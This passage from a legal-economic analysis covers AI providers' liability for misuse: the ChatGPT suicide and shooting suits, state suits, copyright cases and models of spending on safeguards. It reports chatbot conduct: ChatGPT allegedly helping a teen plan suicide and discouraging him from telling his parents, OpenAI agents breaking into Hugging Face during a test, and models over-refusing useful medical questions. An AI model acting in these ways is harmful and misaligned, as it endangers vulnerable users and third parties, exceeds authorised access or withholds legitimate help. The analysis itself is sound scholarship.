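Providers can also argue that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, which courts call a superseding cause. The argument tends to fail when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. A landlord who leaves a building's front door lock broken cannot always blame the burglar, because the lock was meant to keep burglars out. By the same reasoning, a provider that negligently omits a filter for poisoning requests would struggle to argue that a poisoning was unforeseeable.

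But the plaintiff must first establish that the provider owed a duty, and American law seldom requires one person to control another or to protect a stranger from him. Plaintiffs therefore say that the company's product actively helped someone do harm, while defendants say that, in the same conversation, the company merely failed to stop him. Much of the litigation against OpenAI depends on which description judges accept.

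### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They claim strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* page on the case, and also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. The family alleges that ChatGPT helped Adam plan his death, discouraged him from talking to his parents and offered to write a suicide note. ChatGPT sometimes gave him a hotline number, but his parents say he easily got past those warnings.

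In its answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI attributed the harm, to the extent that anything "caused" it, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted by Tangermann in *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*. OpenAI pointed out that he was under age and that its rules forbid using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. According to Asianet Newsable, it also relied on its limitation of liability and on the clause under which users accept outputs at their "sole risk".

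OpenAI's other arguments were about causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. In a public statement quoted by PC Gamer, the company said the complaint contained selective portions of his chats that needed more context. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

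The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the answer "disturbing". He said it ignored the evidence that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market without full testing and had twice changed the model's written guidelines to require it to discuss self-harm. He found it amazing that OpenAI accused Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The contract defence looks weak in this case. Adam was a minor, so his parents can probably cancel the contract, and they accepted no terms when they made their own claim for his death. The disclaimers will not defeat a strict liability claim for his injury if a court finds that ChatGPT is a product, or a gross negligence claim if it finds gross negligence. None of this defeats the misuse defence, which depends on what Adam did rather than on the contract.

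Of the five kinds of use in OpenAI's list, only "unforeseeable use" clearly matches the test for a complete defence. OpenAI would have trouble showing that it could not foresee suicidal teenagers using its model, because it wrote a rule against self-harm and trained the model to offer a hotline number. The rule is also an odd basis for blaming Adam, since it apparently exists to protect people like him. When a psychiatric hospital's suicidal patient harms himself, many American courts will not reduce the hospital's liability on that ground, because preventing such harm was the hospital's job.

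OpenAI can reply that it never took on such a job. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to professionals. That decision may help OpenAI against a claim that ChatGPT failed to rescue the Raines' son, but much less against the allegation that the chatbot made things worse. Causation may be OpenAI's best argument, because a jury could believe that the safeguards were poor and still doubt that better ones would have saved him.

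### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

Other families had sued in several California counties, and the plaintiffs in seven of those cases asked for a single judge to handle the pretrial work. They predicted that OpenAI would raise the same defences each time and noted that few appeal decisions existed on the subject. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, opposed it. According to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on February 3, 2026 for twelve cases, including theirs, and paused them all until a coordination judge took over. The proceeding is called ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431.

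The proceeding before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 suits by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, filed one of the newest suits. The father's lawyers at Tech Justice Law also represent Gates and expect his suit to join the proceeding as well. The central legal question remains whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

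No court in these cases appears to have decided whether OpenAI's terms limit an injury claim. Coordinating the cases delayed the Raines' suit, but one ruling on the disclaimers or on misuse could now affect dozens of others, so a loss on either point would cost OpenAI far more than a loss to a single family.

### Claimants who accepted no terms

The suit over the Florida State University shooting is a clearer test of the misuse defence, because the victim was a bystander. His widow, Vandana Joshi, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack and helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss the suit. It says it could not have known the gunman's intentions and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi has replied that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment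 as a shield, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

OpenAI's arguments concern foreseeability and duty, issues on which a defendant can win outright, and Florida law gives it good reason to focus on them. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a shooting in a Walmart car park, the state's Supreme Court held that a careless company could not reduce its share of the damages by assigning fault to a deliberate criminal. Florida changed that rule in 2023, but only for owners and operators of property. If the widow establishes duty, negligence and causation, OpenAI may have to pay the full damages, including the criminal's share.

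Whether a provider had a duty can depend on what it knew about the particular user. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Her complaint alleges that OpenAI knew he was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. OpenAI said it had suspended his account as soon as it heard of the situation, the day before she sued. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge ordered the account to stay blocked and gave her lawyers access to his chat logs. OpenAI's terms leave suspension to its discretion, but a court could still require suspension at the request of a woman who had never agreed to those terms.

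A state suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother, Adams, and a federal suit concerns his suicide. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the federal case because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything in it, according to the Daily Journal (2026). The suits make the same kinds of claim, but only Soelberg had a contract with OpenAI. OpenAI can cite his terms of use and his own conduct in the federal case, while his mother did nothing that OpenAI could call misuse. Her estate is also asking for an order that would make OpenAI install safeguards in ChatGPT, according to Fortune. A liability cap would not protect OpenAI against such an order.

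Outsiders do not always win. A California appeals court recently refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

A provider's terms can help it against a claimant who never saw them. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI cited the warnings in its terms that ChatGPT "hallucinates" facts, but a judge let the case proceed in January 2024 (Ballard Spahr, 2024). According to Knowing Machines, the company also pointed to the clause that makes users "responsible" for outputs. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the warnings and the journalist's doubts meant that a reasonable reader would not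 have taken the output as fact. The warnings counted as evidence of how a reader would understand the output, not as a waiver by Walters. Such evidence matters in defamation but would be of little use to OpenAI if an output had helped someone commit a shooting.

### Suits by the states

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages but are in separate state courts. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

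These states accepted no terms of service, so OpenAI cannot hold them to its liability caps or arbitration clause. The misuse defence also fits the main charge poorly, because that charge concerns what OpenAI told the public. The states point out that some of OpenAI's guardrails are easy to circumvent. OpenAI could try to blame the user for circumventing them if it were sued over an injury, but in a deception suit the ease of doing so is evidence that its safety claims were false. OpenAI can still cite the warnings in its terms, but under consumer protection law, fine print does not usually excuse a misleading advertisement.

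OpenAI has even less basis for blaming a user in California's suit of November 16, 2026. The suit concerns OpenAI's own AI agents, which broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI was running the test itself and no customer typed a malicious prompt, so a clause about user input does not apply.

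### When the prompt produces a copy

The misuse argument is well developed in copyright cases. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that models had memorised its articles. When its lawyers entered the beginning of an article, ChatGPT continued with hundreds of nearly identical words. OpenAI called this "misuse" and said it was not typical or allowed user activity. On that view, the Times produced the copies by manipulating the chatbot. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that one could just as well sue a toothpick company, because a toothpick contains any article if you do enough measuring and decoding.

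Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, reply that a trained model, unlike a toothpick, is better at producing some texts than others. They say a model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct from it a nearly exact copy of a substantial part of that work. Memorisation happens during training, before anyone types a prompt. A user may extract the copy deliberately, but the model may also "regurgitate" it to someone who wasn't trying to get it. The developer can block certain outputs and can always retrain the model to memorise less. Cooper and Grimmelmann take no position on who should win the lawsuits.

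The Munich Regional Court reached a firmer conclusion in *GEMA v. OpenAI* in November 2025, when it held OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's reproduction of well-known German song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had brought the case. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the outputs because they wrote the prompts. The court rejected this because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and operated them. It also treated the lyrics memorised in the models as copies. The ruling was open to appeal.

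The emphasis on simple prompts leaves OpenAI room to argue that users are responsible when they work hard to extract a text. The comparison with physical harm is also limited, because a copied lyric is itself the infringement, while instructions for a poison hurt nobody until someone acts on them. A provider can therefore argue that the user's later act caused the harm. Still, the Munich judges asked which party had built the capability and could control it, and a court could ask the same about a model that explains poisons to anyone who gives a sympathetic reason.

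### Rules that providers seldom take to court

Henderson and Lemley found that model creators had suspended accounts, but none had sought money or a court order to enforce its terms. They thought cost was a poor explanation for companies of that size. The makers of image models, for example, had brought no private suits against the many people who used those models to create intimate images without consent. One might expect providers to sue people who break their usage rules if they treat those rules as a serious safeguard.

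They suspect the legal basis is weak. Providers probably hold no copyright in a model's outputs, and perhaps none in the model itself. Some courts will not enforce a contract that restricts copying where copyright law does not. Once a user posts an output online, the terms also don't bind the next person who uses it, because that person never agreed to them. This argument concerns a provider's power to restrict what people do with models and has little bearing on whether a disclaimer works when an injured user sues.

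Microsoft came closer to enforcing its usage policy soon after Henderson and Lemley wrote. In December 2024 it sued a group it accused of using stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service and bypassing the guardrails to generate harmful images. But it relied mainly on laws against computer fraud, circumvention of technical protections, trademark infringement and racketeering, which it could have invoked without a usage policy.

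Providers have used their rules far more readily to defend themselves than to pursue users who break them. A plaintiff can therefore argue that a rule the provider doesn't enforce is a poor substitute for a filter. That argument is weaker if the provider has suspended accounts like the one at issue.

### Which defence works against whom

Courts have not yet ruled on most of these combinations in a case against an AI provider. The estimates below apply the doctrines above and assume California law, except in rows that list another jurisdiction.

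| Who sues | Defence available | How likely it is to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Adult user with a physical injury | Disclaimer and cap | Uncertain for ordinary negligence; unlikely for gross negligence or a defective product |
| Adult user with a physical injury | User's own misuse | Likely to reduce the award; a complete defence only if the misuse was unforeseeable |
| Family of an adult user who died | The user's acceptance of risk, and the user's misuse | Acceptance of risk uncertain; misuse may reduce the award |
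| Minor user, or the minor's family | Disclaimer and cap | Unlikely |
| Minor user, or the minor's family | Misuse and lack of causation | Misuse doubtful as a complete defence; causation depends on the evidence |
| EU consumer with a physical injury | Disclaimer and cap | Very unlikely |
| Business customer with a financial loss | Disclaimer and cap | Likely, except for wilful injury and whatever the contract itself excepts |
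| Third party hurt by a user's crime | No contract defence; no duty, or the crime as superseding cause | Uncertain; stronger if the provider had no sign of danger |
| State attorney general alleging deception | No contract defence; user's misuse | Unlikely |
| Copyright holder | User's adversarial prompting | Rejected in Munich for simple prompts; open in the United States |
| State or victim of a provider's own AI agents | No misusing user to blame | Not available |

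## How a carve-out changes what a provider spends on safeguards

A provider sets its budget for refusal training, filters and testing before anyone sues. One benefit of this spending is lower damages later. If the provider's terms already protect it from most damages, that benefit shrinks and so, in theory, does the budget. A simple model from the economics of accidents shows when this happens and how large the effect could be.

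### The provider's calculation

Call the amount the provider spends on hardening x. If successful misuse would cause harm H, and p(x) is the probability that misuse succeeds, the expected harm is p(x)H. It falls as x rises. The provider expects to pay a share s of it, which depends mostly on the tests that courts apply to disclaimers and misuse, and also on how many victims never sue. It loses a further share r through damage to its reputation and lost sales. A provider that cares only about money chooses x to minimise

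x + (s + r)p(x)H

One more dollar of hardening pays for itself as long as it saves the provider more than a dollar. The provider therefore stops where

−(s + r)p′(x)H = 1

Here p′(x) is the change in the probability per extra dollar spent. If the provider bore all the harm, it would keep spending until −p′(x)H = 1. When s + r is less than 1, the provider stops sooner and skips some hardening that would have prevented more than a dollar of harm per dollar spent.

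Hardening normally has diminishing returns, because the first filter blocks crude requests and later improvements catch rarer and cleverer ones. Diminishing returns mean that p″(x) is positive. Differentiating the condition above gives dx/ds = −p′(x) / ((s + r)p″(x)), which is then also positive. So a lower s lowers x, provided that r stays the same and the provider was already spending something.

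Suppose that p(x)H = 100e^(−0.1x), using invented numbers in millions of dollars. Without hardening, misuse causes $100 million of harm a year, and each million spent on hardening removes about a tenth of the remaining harm. The provider then spends x = 10 ln(10(s + r)), which leaves harm of 10/(s + r). The results below assume that reputation plays no part (r = 0).

| Provider's share of harm (s) | Spending on hardening | Remaining harm | Provider's expected payout | Spending plus harm |
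|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0 | 10 | 10 | 33.0 |
| 0.5 | 16.1 | 20 | 10 | 36.1 |
| 0.24 | 8.8 | 41.7 | 10 | 50.4 |

The provider's payout is the same in every row only because, on this particular curve, the rise in harm exactly offsets the fall in the provider's share. The provider therefore saves about $7.3 million when s falls from 0.5 to 0.24, all of it by spending less on hardening. Harm rises by $21.7 million, and the victims bear the whole increase.

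Providers often have to buy a safeguard all or nothing, which can make their spending less sensitive to s, the share of the harm's cost they bear. A $5 million filter that prevents $30 million of harm saves the provider $15 million at s = 0.5 and $7.2 million at s = 0.24, so it is worth buying in both cases. The provider would drop the filter only if contract terms pushed s below about 0.17.

Contract terms also matter little when the harm would bankrupt the provider anyway. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion and a possible catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. A $10 million safety programme cuts the chance of catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, a $50 million programme to 0.5 percent, and a $200 million programme to 0.1 percent. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, the $200 million programme would be cheapest, at $400 million including expected damages.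 But the developer can lose only the $5 billion it has, so the $10 million programme is cheapest for it, at $60 million, compared with $75 million and $205 million for the other two. A contract that halved its legal share of the damages would not change that choice, because $100 billion is still far more than it owns.

Companies seem to behave this way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect in studies of environmental liability, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the same problem in young companies that sell AI legal services. Carve-outs should therefore matter most for harms the provider could afford to pay for, such as a single poisoning or house fire.

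### How terms could halve the provider's share

A full set of standard terms might produce roughly this fall from 0.5 to 0.24. Suppose that 40 percent of the harm falls on users, 20 percent on business customers and 40 percent on third parties (these figures are also invented). Without terms, the provider would be liable half the time in each group. Its terms block 80 percent of the users' claims and 90 percent of the business customers' claims. They block no third-party claims, but indemnities let the provider recover 5 percent of what it pays to third parties.

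| Who suffers the harm | Share of all harm | Provider's part without terms | Provider's part with terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 40% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Business customers | 20% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Third parties | 40% | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Total (s) | 100% | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Most of the fall comes from assuming that the terms defeat 80 percent of users' claims. That figure may be too high for physical injuries, because it is doubtful that courts would enforce the disclaimers against injured users. If the terms defeated only 20 percent of users' claims, s would be 0.36, and the provider would spend $12.8 million instead of $8.8 million.

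The result also depends heavily on who gets hurt. If all the harm fell on third parties, s would be 0.475 and the terms would hardly affect spending. If it all fell on users, s would be 0.1 and the provider in this example would spend nothing. A provider that considered only damages and budgeted separately for each kind of misuse would therefore cut protection against self-harm much more than protection against poisoning someone else.

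In the example, the provider recovers little through indemnities because individuals rarely owe one or can afford to pay it. A provider that sells mainly through solvent businesses can recover more. If it recovered 90 percent of its third-party payouts, s would fall to 0.07, again too low to justify any hardening.

If damage to its reputation also cost the provider 26 cents in lost sales and goodwill for every dollar of harm, s + r would return to 0.5 and spending to $16.1 million. But a provider that had always faced those losses would have spent $20.3 million without the terms, so the terms would still have cut its spending by about a fifth. The cut shrinks as r grows, and at r = 1 it is only $1.9 million.

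The size of r in practice has to be judged from evidence on how providers behave, but it may also depend on the contract. Ramakrishnan points out that lawsuits make a company's safety decisions public, and a clause that moves disputes into private arbitration can keep them out of the news. Such a clause could lower r as well as s.

### Whether customers would pay less for harsh terms

Some economists doubt that the terms matter at all. Hua and Spier (2020) acknowledge in *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* that customers who understand the risks will pay more for a safer product. A company may therefore have good reason to make one even if no court would order it to pay.

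Suppose customers would pay V for a harmless service and know that they will bear a share c of the harm. They will pay V − cp(x)H. The provider's profit is that price minus its own damages, sp(x)H, and its spending on hardening, x, so it chooses x to minimise x + (s + c)p(x)H. A term that moves part of the harm from the provider to its customers lowers s and raises c by the same amount, so the most profitable level of spending does not change.

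In the example, people who agreed to the provider's terms bear the full 0.26 that it sheds. Users bear 0.16 and business customers bear 0.10, including what they pay under indemnities. If they all understood this and paid correspondingly less, the terms would change only the price of the service, and the provider would still spend $16.1 million on safeguards.

The terms could leave everyone better off, because lawsuits are expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) note that getting a dollar to the victim of a product accident costs, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses. The essay *Liability, Disclaimers, and Adverse Selection* describes a car park that disclaims liability and cuts its price by $30. Each customer gains $20 and the owner gains $70 per customer, which implies that liability had cost the owner $100 per customer but was worth only $10 to each customer.

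Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a similar result for business customers. His model has one AI provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety, each firm bargains with it over the fee, and the firms then decide whether to add safety training of their own. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider charges more and safety spending stays the same. By the same logic, a carve-out that moves liability from the provider to the firms would lower the fee without changing safety spending.

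Even in this model, the provider may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry. A safer model benefits every firm that uses it, but the provider collects only part of the gain because each firm bargains separately. The result about moving liability applies only to existing liability. Adding new liability can raise spending, unless most of the new cost is for accidents that safety work cannot prevent. Tsoy studies smaller errors and leaves out catastrophes.

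The objection is strongest for a bank whose lawyers have read the contract and much weaker for individuals, since someone who hasn't read the terms can't demand a discount for a $100 cap. A free plan has no price to cut, so a dissatisfied user can only leave. If business customers in the example took full account of the terms and individual users took none, s + r would be 0.34. The provider would then spend $12.2 million, a little less than halfway back to its original spending.

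Customers who read the terms still need to know how safe the model is. They can't see what the provider spends on hardening, so a provider that doubles that spending cannot charge more for it until customers notice. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) build their model around this problem in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. They assume that users cannot observe what the developer invests in accuracy, so only liability gives it a reason to invest.

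A provider may also spend too little on safeguards because its customers differ. In Hua and Spier's model, some customers get more out of a dangerous product but also have more accidents with it. The company sets its price to keep the customer who is closest to leaving. If that is a light user who rarely has accidents, he cares little about safety and won't mind a disclaimer, so the company disclaims liability and spends too little on safety, at the expense of heavy users. Chatbots may fit this pattern, since someone who asks for recipes twice a week is more likely to cancel over a price rise than someone who confides in the chatbot every night. Hua and Spier conclude that in this case the law has to raise safety through product liability and limits on disclaimers. If the customers with more accidents instead value the product less, the company accepts liability and invests efficiently in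 safety.

Competition does not necessarily make sellers invest more in safety. *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability?* (Choi and Spier, 2014) shows that competing sellers have an incentive to promise less compensation and charge a lower price, because this attracts customers who expect few accidents and are cheap to serve. If every seller does this, compensation and the incentive for safety both end up too low.

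None of these customers pays for the safety of outsiders. James Gates did not buy his wife's subscription, so no discount could have compensated him for the risk. Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about product liability also concern harm to a company's own customers, and their argument from market forces is much weaker when the victim is someone else.

The user might still care about outsiders if she expected to pay for the harm she caused them. Hay and Spier (2003), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, show that if users can pay in full, they should bear the whole cost themselves. They will then take care and also pay extra for a safer product. But a user with $50,000 who does $2 million of damage can lose only the $50,000, so she values safety features far too little. Making only such users liable leads to careless use, poor safety features and too much use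 of the product. (A would-be poisoner is worse still as a customer, because she would prefer a chatbot with no safeguards.)

According to Hay and Spier, when users are all alike and cannot pay in full, the best rule is for the user to pay first and the manufacturer to cover the shortfall, which here is $1.95 million. California's treatment of economic loss can have a similar effect when a provider is found partly at fault. Hay and Spier's rule has drawbacks when users differ. If they differ in wealth, for example, it distorts the manufacturer's choice of safety features, and making only the user liable may be better despite the shortfall.

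### The case for leaving the cost with the user

Economists usually want liability to fall on the least-cost avoider, the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. When misuse is deliberate, that is often the user, who can prevent the harm by choosing not to cause it. The provider would have to distinguish a would-be poisoner from the gardeners and novelists who ask similar questions, and would sometimes mistake them for poisoners.

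Sometimes no affordable safeguard does much good. If each million dollars of hardening in the example removed only half a percent of the harm, the first million would prevent $500,000 of it, and even a provider that paid for all the harm would spend nothing on hardening. A carve-out would then not make the model any less safe. Making the provider liable would only move money from it to the victims, and legal fees would take a large part of that money.

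But identifying the user as the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost helps only if the law can influence her, and a user determined to poison someone ignores even the threat of prison. Exempting the provider also gives her no further reason to behave, because she is liable to her victim either way. If she ignores the law, the party that matters is whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost among those who do respond to the law. For a hosted chatbot, that is often the provider.

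The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), compares a model to a web browser, a calculator or a word processor, whose developers cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. If the law made the creators of such tools liable, he argues, only big businesses with large legal teams could produce them. The comparison works best for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can no longer supervise it, whereas a provider that hosts a chatbot has much more control than the maker of a calculator.

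Ramakrishnan makes this argument more precise. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal the contents. It seems wrong to make the developer pay simply because its model taught him to program. The same lessons help many other people, and the developer receives only part of that benefit. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would hold back abilities that do far more good than harm. For example, its model might refuse questions about safe doses of a common medicine because a few of the people asking intend to hurt themselves.

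To include this loss in the numerical example, suppose that each million dollars spent on hardening also blocks answers worth $1 million to the public, and that the provider would have earned nothing from them. The best amount of hardening falls from $23.0 million to $16.1 million, and the total cost, counting the spending, the lost answers and the remaining harm, is $52.2 million. A provider that pays for all the harm ignores the lost answers and spends $23.0 million, which raises the total to $56.1 million. A provider that pays for half the harm (s = 0.5) happens to spend the best amount, $16.1 million.

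So full liability can be too much, but terms that cut the share to 0.24 go too far the other way. They bring the total to $59.2 million, which is worse than full liability. This depends on the value of the blocked answers. If each $1 million spent on hardening blocked answers worth about $3.2 million, a share of 0.24 would be exactly right. Nobody has good measurements of this value, and it surely differs between a filter for bomb-making instructions and one for medical questions.

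Supporters of strict liability propose making the developer pay for all the harm and subsidising it for the public benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about any particular request. Even a heavily subsidised company loses money when someone misuses its answer about a medicine, so it still has reason to refuse such questions. Only a subsidy for that specific kind of answer would help, and running such a scheme for every use of a general-purpose model would take great expertise.

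He prefers negligence, and he calls the view that developers should never be liable for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". But he thinks courts may need to limit the duty of care in many contexts, and perhaps dismiss weak claims early, so that fear of litigation does not suppress useful abilities.

Under negligence, a carve-out can abruptly reduce what a provider spends on hardening. If a court sets the standard of care at exactly $23.0 million in the first version of the example, without the blocked answers, a provider that spends that much owes nothing, while one that spends less pays a share s of the harm. At s = 0.5, falling short would cost at least $26.1 million in hardening and damages, so the provider meets the standard. At s = 0.24, falling short costs only $18.8 million, so the provider spends just $8.8 million on hardening.

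The switch happens when the share s falls to about 0.37. Terms that lower s from 0.5 to 0.4 would not change the budget, but terms that lower it to just below 0.37 would cut the budget by more than 40 percent. Real providers don't know exactly what a jury will call reasonable, so their spending would probably change more gradually.

### When the provider and the customer can both take care

The hardware retailer whose chatbot explained how to disable a heater's safety cut-off could have tested the chatbot, limited its topics or kept its filters on. OpenAI could have trained the model better. When both parties can reduce the risk, splitting liability evenly gives each too little incentive to do so, because each pays for only half of the harm. Leaving one party with no liability usually weakens its precautions even more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out this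 danger for AI systems involving several parties.

De Chiara and colleagues model the trade-off more precisely. An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that might harm a patient. She can pay for an AI system's recommendation and then put effort into checking whether it is a hallucination (a confident but false answer). The developer decides how much to invest in accuracy.

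An expert who is liable for the harm makes the right choices about when to use the system and when to check it, but the developer has no reason to improve it. If the developer is liable instead, it invests in improving the system, but the expert may check too little. She may also use the system partly to shift the blame, or avoid it because she knows she won't check it properly and fears for her reputation.

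De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert liable is better only when getting her to check is critical. Once the technology is accurate enough to use without checking, the developer should be liable, because developer liability makes the technology even more accurate. The best rule can therefore change as AI improves. Better human checking also has a drawback, since it can lead the developer to invest less in accuracy.

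They also consider a mixed rule that lets the expert escape liability if she fulfilled her duty to check. This makes it even harder to justify putting all the liability on her, although a court would need reliable evidence of what she did. OpenAI's copyright indemnity is similar because the customer has to use the filters to keep its protection. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's promise to cover its customers' copyright claims can also commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement.

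The paper is about hallucinations, and its model assumes an expert who would rather not harm anyone. Criminals don't share that concern, so making them responsible for checking outputs would achieve nothing. The model fits a business customer much better. It supports leaving some liability with the retailer if the retailer's precautions make a real difference, but it gives no reason to exempt the provider when an individual uses a chatbot to commit a crime.

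*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers that join an approved governance scheme from tort claims over user misuse.

### When the attacker reacts

The models so far assume that the person who misuses AI does not respond to better defences. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) studies an attacker who does. In the model, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs to find only one to break in. If the bank gets access to a powerful AI model first, it can repair some flaws before an attack can begin.

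Gans finds that it can be best to make the bank liable for only part of the harm. More liability makes it repair more, but an attacker who expects the repairs will hurry to find a flaw before it is gone. Suppose that raising the bank's liability leads it to spend an extra $5 million, which would prevent $8 million of harm if the attacker kept to his old pace. If he speeds up and the extra spending prevents only $3 million, society has lost $2 million on the change. (These figures are invented to show the mechanism.)

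In this model, only the bank's liability for defending its own software varies. The model does not cover how much the AI's developer should pay, so it does not show that a prompt carve-out for an AI provider is efficient. Someone with a working jailbreak might similarly use it sooner if he expected the provider to fix it soon. But a provider can block an attacker's requests or close his account, which a bank cannot do to someone using another company's AI. Showing that partial liability is best for providers would require a separate model.

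Gans's result also depends on timing and on the initial exposure to attack being small. If the bank has exclusive access for longer, the best level of liability is the same or higher, because the bank can make repairs while the attacker is still locked out. In the main case he studies, full liability becomes best if the period is long enough. But everyone else has to wait for the model, so a shorter period with partial liability can be better. AI companies already stage some releases this way. Ramakrishnan notes that Anthropic gave certain parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure, early access to a powerful model.

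### Drafting is cheaper than hardening

A provider can reduce what it expects to pay by making misuse less likely or by lowering s. Lowering s is often much cheaper. A lawyer can add a line to the list of forbidden uses in a few hours, and more of the prompts that lead to harm then count as breaches. This can strengthen the provider's contract defence against users and let it claim indemnities from businesses in more cases. It may also support the misuse defence against third parties, even though they never agreed to the list and get nothing in return for it.

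Suppose the provider in the example widens its list and s falls from 0.24 to 0.20. With the same safeguards, its expected damages drop from $10 million to $8.3 million. To save as much through hardening, it would have to spend an extra $1.8 million, which is more than it would save. The lower s also makes it profitable to cut spending on hardening from $8.8 million to $6.9 million. The provider ends up $1.8 million better off, while the harm rises by $8.3 million to $50 million.

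Hardening a model can drive away customers, which a contractual ban avoids. If the provider trains its chatbot to refuse questions about gas heaters, real technicians will notice and may switch to a rival. If it only bans such questions in its terms, the chatbot can keep answering the technicians, and the provider has an extra argument against liability if an answer leads to a fire.

This works only if the wider list lowers s. A court may treat a ban as evidence that the provider foresaw the misuse, or give it little weight if the provider never enforces it. A large business customer's lawyers may notice that the new wording widens their client's indemnity and ask for a discount or a change. Individual users seldom have a lawyer read the update, so the provider can widen the list that applies to them at almost no cost.

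## What liability disclaimers did to software security

For decades, software companies have sold programs "as is", under licences that exclude nearly all liability for defects, and for much of that time their products were notoriously easy to attack. This history only partly supports critics of prompt carve-outs, because vendors later improved their security a great deal while keeping the disclaimers.

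### How software came to be sold "as is"

Early software came in a plastic-wrapped box, with a licence printed on the package or tucked inside. Under many of these "shrink-wrap" licences, buyers agreed to the terms by tearing the plastic. Click-through licences later let users agree by pressing a button on screen. American courts were at first wary of enforcing shrink-wrap terms. In *Step-Saver v. Wyse* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a disclaimer printed on a software box because buyer and seller had already made their contract before the box arrived.

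In *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Judge Frank Easterbrook took a friendlier view. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories. It charged consumers about $150 and businesses more. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and resold the listings online, ignoring a licence that allowed only non-commercial use. The full terms were inside the box, but the program displayed them and would not continue until he accepted. Easterbrook held that the terms bound Zeidenberg because he could have read them and returned the software for a refund.

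Nobody in that case had lost money through a defect, but Easterbrook worried that without such licences, sellers would owe consequential damages whenever a program fell short, driving prices "through the ceiling". He trusted competition between vendors to protect buyers better than judges could. He also noted that the licence would not bind someone who found a copy on the street.

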